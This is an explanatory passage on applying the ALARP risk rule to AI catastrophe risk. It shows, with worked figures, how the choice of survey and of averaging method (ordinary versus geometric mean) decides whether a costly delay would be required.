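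Researchers can ask people whether a risk is acceptable without asking for its probability. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that a majority of the national security professionals surveyed saw the risk of an AI catastrophe as at or above what they would tolerate for the sake of global AI leadership. A regulator could use such answers to help set an upper limit on risk, but not to judge whether a particular safeguard is worth its cost.

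### Who supplies the number

A case is strictly undecidable if the rule gives no answer even when every input is known. Except where harms are infinite, ALARP gives an answer to anyone who enters a cost, a factor, a share of risk removed, a probability, a number of lives and a VPF. But it has no way to choose between people who enter different probabilities. This hardly matters for the £1 billion safeguard at r = 10%, but the answer for the £10 trillion delay at a factor of 1 depends on whose p is used.

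An AI developer that would lose money from a delay could use the sceptics' estimate in its risk assessment and cite good forecasters. A regulator that wanted the delay could cite AI Impacts for a higher estimate. Neither would have to misstate any evidence, and a court would have no accident record to help it choose between the estimates. The burden of proof helps the regulator only partly, because someone must still say what would count as proof that p is below 0.6%.

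The government could take the choice from both by publishing an official probability, as it does with the VPF, but it would then have to choose whom to ask. Researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a mean of 16.2%. The audience at a public event at Harvard gave a mean of 50.5% on a similar question, but they had chosen to attend a discussion of the subject. FRI's panel includes forecasters with tested records, though on shorter-term and more ordinary questions.

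The method of combining the answers can matter just as much. The ordinary average of the sceptics' 0.12% and the concerned group's 20% is about 10%, but the geometric mean, which is the same ratio away from each figure, is 1.5%. At a factor of 1, a £10 trillion delay that removed 2% of the risk would break even if the probability of catastrophe were 3.1%. ALARP would therefore require the delay under the ordinary average but not under the geometric mean.

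An official figure would also need a date for revision. The AI Impacts median rose from 5% to 10% between the 2023 and 2024 surveys. If the official figure had followed it, a measure with a break-even probability of 7% would have become compulsory, even for a developer whose model and safeguards had not changed.
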